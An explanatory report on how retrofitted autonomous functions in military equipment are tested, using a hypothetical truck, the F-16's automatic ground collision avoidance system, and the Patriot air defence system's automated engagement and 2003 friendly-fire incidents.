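# Testing autonomous functions added to existing military systems

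## Why adding one autonomous function changes what must be tested

Military test and evaluation is the process of finding out what equipment can do and where it fails before troops depend on it. Most equipment now in service was tested with a person at the controls. Over the past few decades, armed forces have added autonomous functions to some of it. An autonomous function is a task that a machine carries out by its own decisions once a person has delegated it, such as pulling a fighter out of a dive or steering a truck behind the one in front. Adding new equipment or software to an existing system is a retrofit, and the system as tested and approved before the retrofit is the baseline system. Even a retrofit that consists of only a camera and a box of electronics may invalidate much of the evidence behind the original approval.

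### Who tests, and for what decision

The Defense Science Board (2024), which independently advises the US Secretary of Defense, treats testing as the part of systems engineering that gives people enough confidence to operate a system in a complex environment. The United States divides this testing into two parts.

During design, the manufacturer's engineers and independent government teams carry out developmental testing to find faults and check the system against its specification. In *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, Tate and Sparrow (2018) list the purposes of this testing, which include verifying the design, measuring how far technical risk has fallen and checking that the contractor delivered what the contract required. A programme manager uses the results to decide whether to change the design and whether the system is ready for the next stage.

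That stage is operational testing, where typical users work with the system under realistic conditions to see whether it does its job. Each US armed service has a test agency for this, separate from the office that develops the system, and a Pentagon director approves the test plans for programmes under oversight and reports to Congress. The results inform the decision to produce the system in quantity and send it to units. A truck that meets its whole specification can still fail operational testing because soldiers overload it or cannot repair it in the rain.

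When a system changes, testers repeat earlier tests to check that nothing that worked has broken. This regression testing is necessary for a retrofit but far from sufficient, because the earlier tests cover only the old functions. They don't measure whether the new autonomous function makes good choices.

### Automation, autonomy and artificial intelligence

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) is the current American reference on these terms. In its definition, autonomy "refers to an agent or machine being delegated to perform a task" and able to operate without external control. Artificial intelligence is the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, and machine learning is the subset in which machines learn from data without explicit programming. Artificial intelligence is therefore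 one way to carry out a delegated task, but a vehicle that plans its route with elaborate hand-written rules can be autonomous without any machine learning. The distinction affects testing because engineers can measure an AI component's performance on its own, but they have to judge autonomy in the whole system on a mission.

The guidebook doesn't define automation, but it excludes "automatic systems without complex rules" and "automation of tasks for human-operated systems" from its scope. These exclusions suggest that automation means either a fixed response to a fixed condition or help for a person who stays in charge. Scheidt (2016), in *A Holistic Look at Testing Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes automatic from autonomous control by the operator's role. Remote control is like a pilot flying a plane, automatic control is like a pilot setting an autopilot, and autonomous control is like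 a commander giving a pilot an objective.

Retrofits are hard to place on either side of this border. An automatic manoeuvre in a crewed vehicle could be classed as automation, which the guidebook excludes, or as a delegated decision, which it covers. For a tester, the label matters less than whether the machine has to assess a situation before it acts. If it does, most of the difficulties below apply.

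### One evasive turn, five changes

A hypothetical army truck has a human driver and has been in service for twenty years. Engineers add a forward-facing camera and radar, a computer, and a motor on the steering column. If the computer calculates that the truck is about to hit something and the driver has not reacted, the motor turns the wheel. This addition changes who decides, how the parts interact, what the driver does, which conditions matter, and how long a test result stays valid.

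An earlier test result still applies only where the test's assumptions still hold. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) applies this reasoning to command software, and the same analysis can be done for a truck. The paper derives eight assumptions about the system under test from 240 test practices, then explains how software that acts more independently violates each one.

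Before the retrofit, the driver decided whether to swerve, and no one tested that decision as a property of the truck. *Evolving T&E to Enable DoD's Future* (Brown, 2016), a briefing by the Pentagon's developmental test chief, describes how testing changes when a machine takes over such decisions. For a machine that executes preprogrammed commands, testers measure position, path, speed and separation. Once it makes even simple decisions based on its surroundings, they must also verify that it perceived the situation correctly and that its action was intended. If a truck avoids a pedestrian because its camera mistook a shadow for a wall, testers should be alarmed even though the truck moved correctly.

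The computer can fail to turn the truck when it should, or turn it when nothing is there, which testers call a nuisance activation. The second error is hard to rule out, and Tate and Sparrow use a rifle to explain why. A rifle's safety certificate covers whether it explodes, burns the user or shoots where the user points it. Armies rely on screening and training to keep soldiers from firing it at friendly troops, and nobody asks the rifle's designer to prove that this will never happen. When a machine makes the decision, the design has to prevent what training used to prevent, and the programme needs evidence that catastrophic failures no one has yet identified are extremely rare. The programme can still use everything in the old file that describes how the truck responds to a given steering input, such as turning circle, stopping distance and rollover angle, but the drivers' record of avoiding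 collisions does not transfer to the computer.

Even the surviving test results are conditional. The rollover tests recorded what happens when a person turns the wheel, and a motor may turn it faster. The motor also draws current from an electrical system that engineers sized without it, and it may make the vehicle swerve while the anti-lock brakes are working. The Department of Defense warns of such problems: software that makes wrong assumptions about the hardware, a navigation algorithm that assumes mobility the vehicle lacks, or a delay in one component that causes a fault downstream. A system can fail even when every component works properly by itself. Test results for the cargo bed and fuel tank remain valid because those parts share no power, data or load path with the new equipment. Steering, brakes and electrical supply need regression testing, with inputs as abrupt as the motor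 can produce.

The driver's job changes too. The guidebook distinguishes a human in the loop, who must approve each action, from a human on the loop, who watches and intervenes when necessary, and a human out of the loop, who does neither. The truck's driver is nominally on the loop, but if the turn takes less than a second, the driver can't intervene and is out of the loop until it ends. The driver then regains control of a truck heading in a different direction. Testers therefore have to examine the function with and without human action, the handover in each direction, and the case where the design requires a person to intervene and nobody does.

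Tate and Sparrow recount that early aircraft autopilots were fairly easy to engineer to hold a heading and an altitude, but that it was much harder to work out procedures that let pilots and autopilots cooperate without occasional crashes. Autonomous steering could cause similar problems in the truck, where a startled driver may fight the wheel and a relaxed one may stop watching the road. Old findings about the cab, such as what the driver can see and reach, still hold. Testers have to study reaction time, workload and training again, because the old findings on these describe a driver who was always steering.

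Adding an autonomous function means testing under conditions that did not matter before. Steering gear can be tested on a dry track at either noon or dusk, but a camera needs testing at both, as well as in dust, in low sun, with snow on the verge and with a parked vehicle in an unusual colour. Testers may not think to list some of the relevant factors. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vision component that appears to recognise stop signs but is actually responding to a certain shade of red.

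Testers of ordinary equipment handle large numbers of conditions by sampling. A tyre maker cannot test every combination of surface, temperature and moisture, so statisticians pick a small set and infer the results for the rest. Tate and Sparrow give four requirements for this to work: testers know which factors matter, there are not too many of them, performance changes smoothly between the sampled points, and testers know beforehand where it will change sharply. Tyres meet these requirements because physics explains how they behave, but perception software generally does not, and it faces far more combinations than anyone could test by driving. The truck's earlier results for heat, cold, gradient and mud still hold for its mechanical parts, but they do not define the new function's operating envelope (the range of conditions in which it is approved for use), which may be much narrower than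 the truck's own.

Lastly, the software keeps changing after approval. Developers may update it every week, while the truck's axles stay the same. The Department of Defense concedes that its traditional acquisition pathways are based on the assumption that a deployed system is static and needs no more testing. But a test result applies only to the software version tested. If the software also learns during use, the result describes only how it behaved at the time of the test. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Its users might barely notice the change until they send it across brown ground.

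Missions also change. Designers built the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for static targets such as buildings, and aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. Crews routinely adapt in this way, using their judgement where test evidence is missing. An evasive-turn function tested on roads and then used in a crowded port has no such judgement to draw on. The test evidence that remains valid after an update is mostly about parts the update cannot affect, which is a reason to keep safety-critical code separate from the rest. Engineers can also add run-time assurance, a simple trusted monitor that overrides the complex software before it breaks a limit. US weapons policy requires retesting for some of these changes.

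### Handicaps and advantages of an existing platform

If the truck drives into a wall without swerving, the sensor may have missed the wall, the perception software may have classified it as fog, the reasoning stage may have classified it as harmless, or the last stage may have selected the wrong action. To tell these apart, testers need a record of what passed between the stages and what the steering and brakes were doing. In a vehicle built for a human driver, the driver learns its state from the gauges, the engine noise and the feel of the wheel, and there may be no data port for recording any of that. Brown argued that testers who see only the end response need significantly more testing before they can trust a system, and that they can trust it sooner and more cheaply if they can also see how the sensors and actuators perform and how the software works internally.

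Where a port exists, nobody may have documented its output. The original manufacturer had no reason to describe internal messages to outsiders and may consider them its property. Tate and Sparrow expected vendors to see test instrumentation as an attempt to obtain intellectual property that the government had not paid for. Old computers also limit testing. Decision software needs processor time, memory and power, and a computer sized for the tasks of two decades ago has little to spare for running the function, let alone recording it. Adding a second computer is the obvious remedy, but it creates another link between old and new equipment that also needs testing.

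The least visible handicap of a retrofit is that the original requirements omit what human operators already knew. A truck's requirements, for example, didn't say to avoid people in preference to bushes, because every driver knew that. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense notes that concepts of operations leave many assumptions unstated for this reason, and that writing them out afterwards is harder than it looks. Its example is a robot arm ordered both to touch no objects and to grasp a tool, which conflict as written. The Department also notes that safety is harder to achieve when engineers add monitors after initial development, which a retrofit can hardly avoid.

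However, a retrofit has the large advantage of starting from a known vehicle. Bridge designers know roughly what load a bridge will carry before it is built, but Tate and Sparrow found no comparable engineering science for autonomous behaviour. In a new robotic truck, both the chassis and the decision-making would be unproven, so any odd result could come from either. With an existing truck, testers can usually suspect the new parts first. Years of accident reports also show where drivers hit things and how often, which gives testers a list of scenarios and a standard to beat.

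Often a safety operator, aboard or at a remote station, can also take over. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes such an arrangement for a two-seat Quad City Challenger 2 light aeroplane fitted with an autonomy kit called Ribbit. The aircraft could taxi, take off, fly and land by itself at airports with runways, while remote pilots and test engineers followed its state live from a ground station. A safety operator lets testers try software they do not yet trust. However, every early intervention hides what the machine would have done next, so the data describe the machine and the operator together. The operator may also offer no protection during a manoeuvre that lasts under a second. An off switch is useful because the baseline evidence applies again when the function is off, provided someone has tested that the switch really disconnects the motor.

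### How earlier defence studies saw the problem

In April 2011 the US Secretary of Defense named autonomy one of seven priorities for science and technology spending. The group formed to pursue it identified four technical challenges, including testing and verification (Department of Defense, 2018). The Defense Science Board, which produced *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), thought the armed forces were using too little autonomy. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, the board meant automating a particular function within programmed limits, not free-roaming machines, which comes close to describing a retrofit. Autonomy COI (2015), a Pentagon briefing, repeated two of the board's recommendations, to buy autonomy software separately from the vehicle and to create developmental and operational test techniques specific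 to autonomy.

By 2016 the emphasis had moved to trust. The Defense Science Board's summer study that year concluded that removing general barriers to the use of autonomy, including doubts about its trustworthiness, was far more important and urgent than any single programme. Brown said in a talk the same year that exhaustive testing was impossible and that autonomy disrupts repeatability, completeness, safety and the clear definition of the system under test. Two years later Tate and Sparrow predicted that regression testing would often continue after fielding. They knew of several tools in development that would search for a system's weak spots automatically, but none had become a standard test tool. *Analyzing the Challenges and Obstacles to Developing and Fielding Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Williams and Lawson, 2020) still described an acquisition process that the department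 had set up for equipment with a person in the loop.

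## Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

Since 2014, the F-16 fighter has carried a real counterpart to the truck's evasive turn, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). When the jet is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS takes the controls, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. It is meant to prevent crashes in which pilots fly undamaged fighters into the ground, usually because they are disoriented, fixed on a target or unconscious after a hard turn. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports 34 such accidents in US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

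Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-16 had received six different manual warning systems and that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Unconscious pilots could not act on a warning, and conscious pilots often got it too early, so they ignored it or switched the system off.

### From stored map to pull-up

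Auto GCAS needs no new sensors. Before take-off the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights, and in flight the jet's satellite and inertial navigation locate it on that map. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a 2009 briefing by NASA's project manager, Skoog, describes the remaining steps.

The software scans the stored terrain heights in a fan or circle, sorts them by distance and keeps only the highest point in each distance band, which produces a two-dimensional skyline. It also predicts the path the jet would follow if a recovery began now. This path consists of a short delay, the recovery manoeuvre and a straight climb, and the prediction accounts for the jet's mass, external load and available thrust. The software repeats both calculations continuously. As soon as the predicted path touches the skyline, an autopilot rolls the jet upright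 and pulls about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until the jet is clear of the terrain, then returns control to the pilot.

The system compares the terrain with the path the jet would follow in a recovery, rather than its current path. A pilot can therefore dive at a target without triggering the system, as long as a pull-up would still work. Before an automatic recovery, converging chevrons appear on the head-up display and an alert sounds. The pilot can cancel the recovery at any time or pull harder. Burns said the first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g and levelled out roughly 1,300 feet higher than the automatic recovery would have.

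In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student woke to the instructor's voice and began pulling as well, but the recovery had already started (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*).

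Hobbs and colleagues treat Auto GCAS as a case of run-time assurance, with the pilot as the complex controller and the software as the trusted monitor. They distinguish states that meet the safety constraint from states that are safe. A state x meets the constraint if φ(x) ≥ 0, where φ could be the jet's height above the terrain. A jet 50 metres up in a vertical dive meets the constraint but will still crash. A state is safe only if some available control keeps φ at or above zero from then on. Working out every safe state for a fighter is hard, so Auto GCAS does the easier task of checking whether one predetermined escape manoeuvre would work from the present state. The monitor doesn't depend on whether a person or a computer is flying, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies the idea to a newer monitor on a modified F-16.

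### Why preventing collisions came last

Skoog listed the design criteria in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a pilot is no worse off than in an unmodified F-16 if Auto GCAS fails to act. A wrong intervention, however, can kill a pilot who was in no danger, and pilots will turn the system off if it annoys them, as they did with the warnings. Auto GCAS therefore does not intervene when it detects that its data may be unreliable, and the designers accepted that it would fail to prevent some crashes.

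Each priority led to something testers could measure. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* states the first in full: the system must not make the jet depart from controlled flight, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger. One test objective was therefore to determine whether a pilot's body could withstand the recoveries. The second priority requires the system not to interfere with low-level flight, ground attack, air combat or close formation. Testers turned this into an evaluation of mission impact that included dedicated nuisance tests. For the third, they had to show that the system prevented collisions across the flight envelope. They planned runs from 200 knots to maximum speed, in dives up to vertical, upright and inverted, with different external loads and over different terrain.

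The tests were also meant to measure the error budget, which is how much the navigation solution, the terrain map and the autopilot's precision each contribute to the total uncertainty about where the jet will pass over the ground. These errors affect both of the lower priorities. If the map is off by tens of metres, the designers have to add a buffer to cover the error. A larger buffer makes the system activate earlier and interfere with low flying, but if the buffer is too small, the jet can hit a ridge that the map shows slightly too low. Testers had to measure the errors as well as record whether the jet missed the ground, because a jet with a poorly designed system could have missed it by luck.

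### The test flights of 2009 and 2010

The test aircraft was a two-seat F-16D with production flight controls. The Air Force was still flight-testing its avionics software, so the baseline was not entirely settled. Engineers recorded data-bus traffic, head-up display video and voice, and ran separate wires to record throttle position and the speed brake. Controllers watched some of this data live from a modified trailer with eight workstations.

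Skoog planned the flying in blocks. The first blocks were a check of the instruments and then regression tests of the existing F-16 systems, since new software now had authority over the flight controls. Another early block tested the pilot-activated recovery, a separate feature that lets a disoriented pilot call for the same kind of automatic recovery and that testers also needed as an escape route. Collision-avoidance runs followed over smooth ground and mountains, first with generous margins and later with smaller ones. Nuisance tests began with structured manoeuvres, moved to unstructured flying and ended in an operational assessment. The plan also allowed for autopilot changes and new Auto GCAS features partway through, with a second round of regression tests at that point for both the old F-16 systems and the Auto GCAS functions that had already flown.

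Testers simulated every smooth-terrain run before flying it. They then used the flights to check the simulation and to collect data where it was known to be poor. This made sense because testers can simulate thousands of dives but can't use the simulator alone to find errors in its model of the terrain or autopilot.

### Available reaction time

Skoog argued that time is a better safety measure for dive tests than minimum height, the more obvious choice. The measure Skoog used was available reaction time, which is how much longer the jet could delay its recovery and still miss the ground. At zero, the jet has to pull up immediately.

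A jet flying at 450 knots (about 231 metres per second) covers 347 metres along its flight path in 1.5 seconds, and the height it loses in that time depends on the dive angle. It loses more height during the pull-up. For an idealised pull-up at constant speed v and constant load factor n from dive angle γ, this further loss is (v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]. With n = 5 at 450 knots, this gives about 180 metres from a 30-degree dive and 640 metres from a 60-degree dive, ignoring the roll and the time the g-force takes to build. Including the 1.5 seconds before the pull-up, the jet needs about 350 metres of height in the shallow dive and 940 in the steep one. A fixed floor of 500 metres would therefore trigger recovery earlier than necessary in the shallow dive and too late to avoid the ground in the steep one, while allowing 1.5 seconds of reaction time gives the pilot the same chance to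 react in both.

The first flights over smooth terrain kept a margin of at least 4 seconds. Testers then repeated selected dives, modelled on real accidents, with margins of 3, 2 and 1.5 seconds. The minimum was 1.5 seconds, but they stopped sooner if the crew reached the limit of their comfort. At 450 knots, an aircraft travels about 926 metres in 4 seconds, 694 in 3, 463 in 2 and 347 in 1.5. The crew watched the ground while the control room watched altitude, dive angle, bank, airspeed and system status, and either could end a run. On a mountain run at Warlock Peak, if the controller called an abort before the automatic recovery had begun, the pilot was to squeeze the gun trigger, which engaged the pilot-activated recovery, and also recover manually.

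A safety operator in the hypothetical truck might not have time to step in. On the F-16, the testers controlled how much time there was to step in, and shortened it only after the earlier runs had matched the predictions.

The margin is smaller in service. Burns told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots who flew many different manoeuvres towards the ground did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, so the team designed the system to activate with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of available reaction time. At 450 knots, an aircraft travels 58 to 185 metres in that time. If the test and service margins are measured in the same way, the planned dives over smooth ground stopped at about twice the largest margin the operational system would leave, and the evidence for shorter margins came from a simulation that the flights had checked at longer ones. This is an extrapolation,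 but a reasonable one, because the physics of a pull-up does not change abruptly in the last second.

### Testing for activations nobody wanted

The gap between 1.5 and 0.8 seconds makes a nuisance-free system possible. A pilot who is awake and knows where the ground is will normally have pulled up by 1.5 seconds. A pilot still diving at 0.8 seconds has probably lost track of the ground or lost consciousness. The software therefore does not need to infer what the pilot intends, a function that would be far harder to test.

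*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) gives a criterion that engineers can check after each activation to tell whether the recovery started too early. The recovery must use the largest command allowed, such as the maximum pitch rate or load factor, and the jet's closest distance to the ground must equal a preset keep-out distance. The recovery started too early if the jet stayed farther from the ground than that or could have recovered with a gentler pull.

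Collision tests cannot show whether the system activates unnecessarily, because the pilot is deliberately heading for the ground. On the programme's last flight, the crew flew accident profiles and also flew low from Edwards Air Force Base to Death Valley and through the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada to check for nuisance activations. A Lockheed Martin engineer aboard saw dirt coming up off the desert floor but no nuisance activations, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010). This is one account of one flight, from an engineer who had worked on the design since 1989.

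The whole programme took 141 flight hours. Even if no nuisance activation had occurred in that time, the usual statistical rule for zero events would exclude only rates above about one in 47 hours, a rate pilots would find intolerable. Testers can learn more from each hour by choosing the flying most likely to provoke nuisance activations, but the result still depends on whether they guess correctly what will provoke them. Fabara reported that by 2012 engineers had adjusted the trajectory predictions, recoveries, altitude buffers and pilot interface to widen protection and reduce nuisance activations, which suggests that the testers had missed some provocations, or at least that the design had not been finished.

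### Reconciling the counts

Published totals for automatic recoveries during testing range from 1,600 to 2,500, but they don't all cover the same flights. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base reported more than 1,600 recoveries in 103 flights and over 141 hours. Shapiro's total of 1,670 for the same 103 flights is consistent with that. These figures average about 16 recoveries per flight, or about one every five minutes.

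Fabara, writing from Edwards in November 2012, gave a figure of "more than 2,000", apparently for the same project. By then the test squadron there had been flying the production version for about a year, so the larger number may include some of those flights, or recoveries that pilots triggered themselves. The lower figure is safer to use because it comes with a flight count and hours. The figure of over 2,500 is for an earlier research aircraft, the AFTI/F-16. According to Skoog, that aircraft was used for 22 years of development flying on both ground and air collision avoidance, with more than 40 evaluation pilots. The system saved the aircraft in 1995.

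Shapiro also reports that the 1,670 recoveries took place "without a single failure". If that is accurate and the runs were independent, the failure rate is below about 0.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This applies only to dives like those flown, which crews had planned and simulated. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, says that scripted developmental flights supply engineering data and are not meant to prove that a system meets a rigorous safety requirement. Operational testing is mainly meant to show that ordinary pilots can tolerate the alerts in unscripted flying. For the F-16, operational testing ended at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in the summer of 2014, shortly before fielding, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF to begin fielding F-16 collision avoidance system*.

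AFRL's public page on the system, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, says it can prevent 98 per cent of fatal ground collisions. This figure needs more caution. Skoog's estimate of the system's effectiveness was already 98 per cent in *Software proves effective in avoiding aircraft crashes* (Cragg, 2009), published in the month when the 103 flights were due to begin, so the figure cannot have come from those flights.

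### Twelve years of service

AFRL's latest count is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, up from 10 aircraft and 11 pilots in an earlier count. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists one more of each, 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli arm gave the same figures as minimums on 2 December 2026, while announcing that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s. Neither tally supports the figure of "hundreds of pilots" that Focus Taiwan reported from a Taiwanese defence researcher.

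These numbers are credible because each save is recorded. In the Arizona case, the instructor did not know whether the student or the software had pulled up until they watched the tape. The Air Force had projected that the system would save 10 lives and 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the fleet, and it has already passed the first figure and come close to the second. However, the tally does not count nuisance activations or recoveries that came too late, and Thuloweit mentions that in 2016 the Edwards testers were still checking fixes for problems found in the field.

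Some F-16s have still crashed, for different reasons. Two pilots flew into the ground in November and December 2014, as installation of Auto GCAS was starting. A colleague whom the system had saved wrote that it might have prevented both crashes if the Air Force had installed it sooner.

Auto GCAS needs a reliable position to place the jet on its map, and other crashes show how that position can be lost. In December 2023 an F-16 from Kunsan in South Korea lost its combined satellite and inertial navigation unit and then the backup, in bad weather, and the pilot ejected, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea*. In another crash in South Korea that year, a partial electrical failure began 11 seconds after take-off and disabled the navigation system and Auto GCAS in less than 30 seconds, according to the same magazine's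 *New report fiery F-16 crash South Korea cause*. A pilot in cloud with no horizon display has a particularly strong need for Auto GCAS, but the same fault can disable both. Under the "do no harm" requirement, Auto GCAS must not act without a reliable position, since a pull-up based on a wrong one could be fatal. The function's operating envelope is therefore narrower than the jet's.

Taiwan had a similar case in January 2026, when Captain Hsin Po-yi died after his jet's navigation malfunctioned and he became separated from the lead jet in cloud and disoriented. Taiwan had not yet fitted its older F-16s with Auto GCAS. The government watchdog found that Auto GCAS would not have directly addressed a navigation failure, but urged the air force to install it faster, according to Focus Taiwan's *Control Yuan orders Air Force to make changes after fatal F-16V crash*.

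The death of Major Stephen Del Bagno of the Thunderbirds display team in April 2018 is the hardest case to classify. Air Force Times reported in *Report Thunderbirds pilot killed in crash lost consciousness in high G maneuver* (2018) that Del Bagno flew inverted for about 22 seconds, started a descending half-loop, reached 8.56 g and lost consciousness. Auto GCAS was built to prevent this kind of accident, but the crash counts as a failure of the system only if the jet had it and it was switched on.

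### Older jets without software to modify

On the later F-16s, Blocks 40 and 50, Auto GCAS required only a software update because their flight control computers were already digital. Earlier models have analog computers, and as Burns put it, "there was no software to modify". AFRL's solution was the Hybrid Flight Control Computer, which adds digital processor cards and a new motherboard to the old analog unit. *Collision avoidance technology expands to F-16 aircraft* (Woodard, 2013) describes it as a way to bring the function to jets that lack digital flight controls.

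This retrofit has the same name, but it is different for a tester because the computer that moves the control surfaces has changed. The recovery logic may carry over, but testers need new evidence that the computer does everything else correctly. Existing capabilities and interfaces stay unchanged under the upgrade contract for as many as 750 of these computers, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to upgrade Taiwan F-16 flight-control computer avionics*. If regression tests confirm this, they have less to cover.

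A researcher quoted by Focus Taiwan said Taiwan's 139 older jets also need rewiring and structural changes. According to TVBS, the defence minister expected to finish installing the collision avoidance system by the end of 2027. By May 2026, the air force planned to start software updates in July and hardware updates in September, and to have the system fully operational by 2028 (Focus Taiwan, *F-16 collision avoidance system to go fully operational in 2028*, 2026).

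### How far the example carries

Lockheed Martin's programme manager, Ed Griffin, has called Auto GCAS the leading edge of autonomy on crewed aircraft. Its testing is a good model because the team turned ranked priorities into test objectives, ran regression tests before and after each major change, and reduced the margin in measured steps. Hobbs and colleagues argue that the approach generalises because verifying a simple monitor that enforces safety gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat that verification when the main controller changes.

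But the argument holds only if engineers can specify the limit and the escape manoeuvre works reliably. Ground collision avoidance meets both conditions. The ground doesn't move and has been mapped, a collision is unambiguous, and pulling up is nearly always right. The function makes one decision, and testers can measure its error in metres or fractions of a second. It is so narrow that official guidance on testing autonomy may not cover it. Few delegated tasks are like this. A function that must distinguish soldiers from civilians, for example, has no measure equivalent to height above the terrain.

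Testing took up only part of the time between the start of work in the mid-1980s and fielding in 2014, so the long development is a weaker objection than it looks. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, data storage in the 1980s was too limited for operational jets. The Air Force then halted the programme in the 1990s because of accident data. In 2003, Pete Mapes, a military physician, found that those data lacked the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. Serious work began in 2007 and led to fielding about seven years later, but the team had already been test-flying the idea for two decades and knew what pilots would accept. Planners of a programme that starts from nothing should not expect the same pace.

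The design has needed changes on other aircraft. The F-22 kept the recovery manoeuvre but replaced the terrain scan with a preset altitude. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* (Trombetta, 2016) describes the study and flight testing of a version for heavy aircraft that chooses among several escape paths, because a loaded transport may not be able to climb over the mountain ahead. The US Navy is about to start installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026).

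Avoiding other aircraft is harder than avoiding the ground. AFRL's air-to-air system chooses one of nine manoeuvres and has to coordinate that choice with the other jet. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. and UK Are Developing Collision Avoidance Tech for the F-35* (2025), both aircraft need a datalink that updates positions at least 20 times per second. Ground and air collision avoidance can also conflict, because a pull-up to clear the ground can put the jet in another aircraft's path, and a turn to avoid another aircraft can send the jet into a hillside. AFRL therefore made combining the two functions a separate phase of the programme, with its own flight tests.

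## Automated engagement in the Patriot air defence system

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Unlike Auto GCAS, which does not have to identify the ground, Patriot has to classify each object on its radar before it can act, and a mistake can kill a friendly pilot. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen after the computer reported missiles where there were only friendly jets.

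### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has one radar, up to eight launchers and a control van with a crew of two. The radar detects an object and follows it as a track. The computer classifies the track by the object's flight profile and by whether the object answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The crew adds information from other units and applies the rules of engagement.

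*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the operator's role in an engagement depends on the system's mode. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot holds fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, which US weapons policy treats as a separate category of supervised defence, it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with such systems, has one main complaint about automatic mode, which is that it is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the computer's logic during an engagement.

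### How much of Patriot is a retrofit

Patriot's original design included an automatic mode. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that they had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft. Studies done before Patriot entered service in the mid-1980s found the logic too "brittle" (unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations) to use against aircraft, and the Army told crews not to use the mode.

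Upgrades extended the Patriot anti-aircraft system to new kinds of target. The Army's *Test and Evaluation Plan* for a later version (Ash, Coard et al., 1996) reports that upgrades in 1988 and 1990 added a limited defence against tactical ballistic missiles such as the Iraqi Scud. The upgrade it covers added software to recognise anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. A later upgrade added the PAC-3 interceptor, which has its own seeker and destroys its target by colliding with it.

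Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a crew to direct each step, so in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic mode. The retrofit therefore led them to routinely use a mode the Army had advised against, and to run the equipment for longer. Near the end of the war, a timing error that had grown during long continuous operation caused a Patriot to fail to intercept a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, reports that specialists had already written a patch but doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

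Patriot's change of mission was complete by 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005) says in its summary report *Patriot System Performance* that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq. It was there to stop ballistic missiles, and it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Both fatal errors involved target types that the upgrades had addressed, so the case counts as a retrofit of target classification and mission, but not of automatic firing.

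### Three incidents in 2003

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As the second began its descent, at about 18,000 feet, a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew challenged the track, got no reply and fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

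*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, attributes the accident partly to Patriot's classification criteria. Programmers had based these on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and limited to the known Iraqi threat.

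The battery's encrypted IFF equipment worked, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, which the battery had not loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its only contact with battalion headquarters was a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

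The British inquiry says the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two may have measured from different points, but neither explains its figure. The inquiry's figure deserves more weight because the inquiry had witness statements from both countries. The longer time also makes the outcome look more avoidable, because the inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

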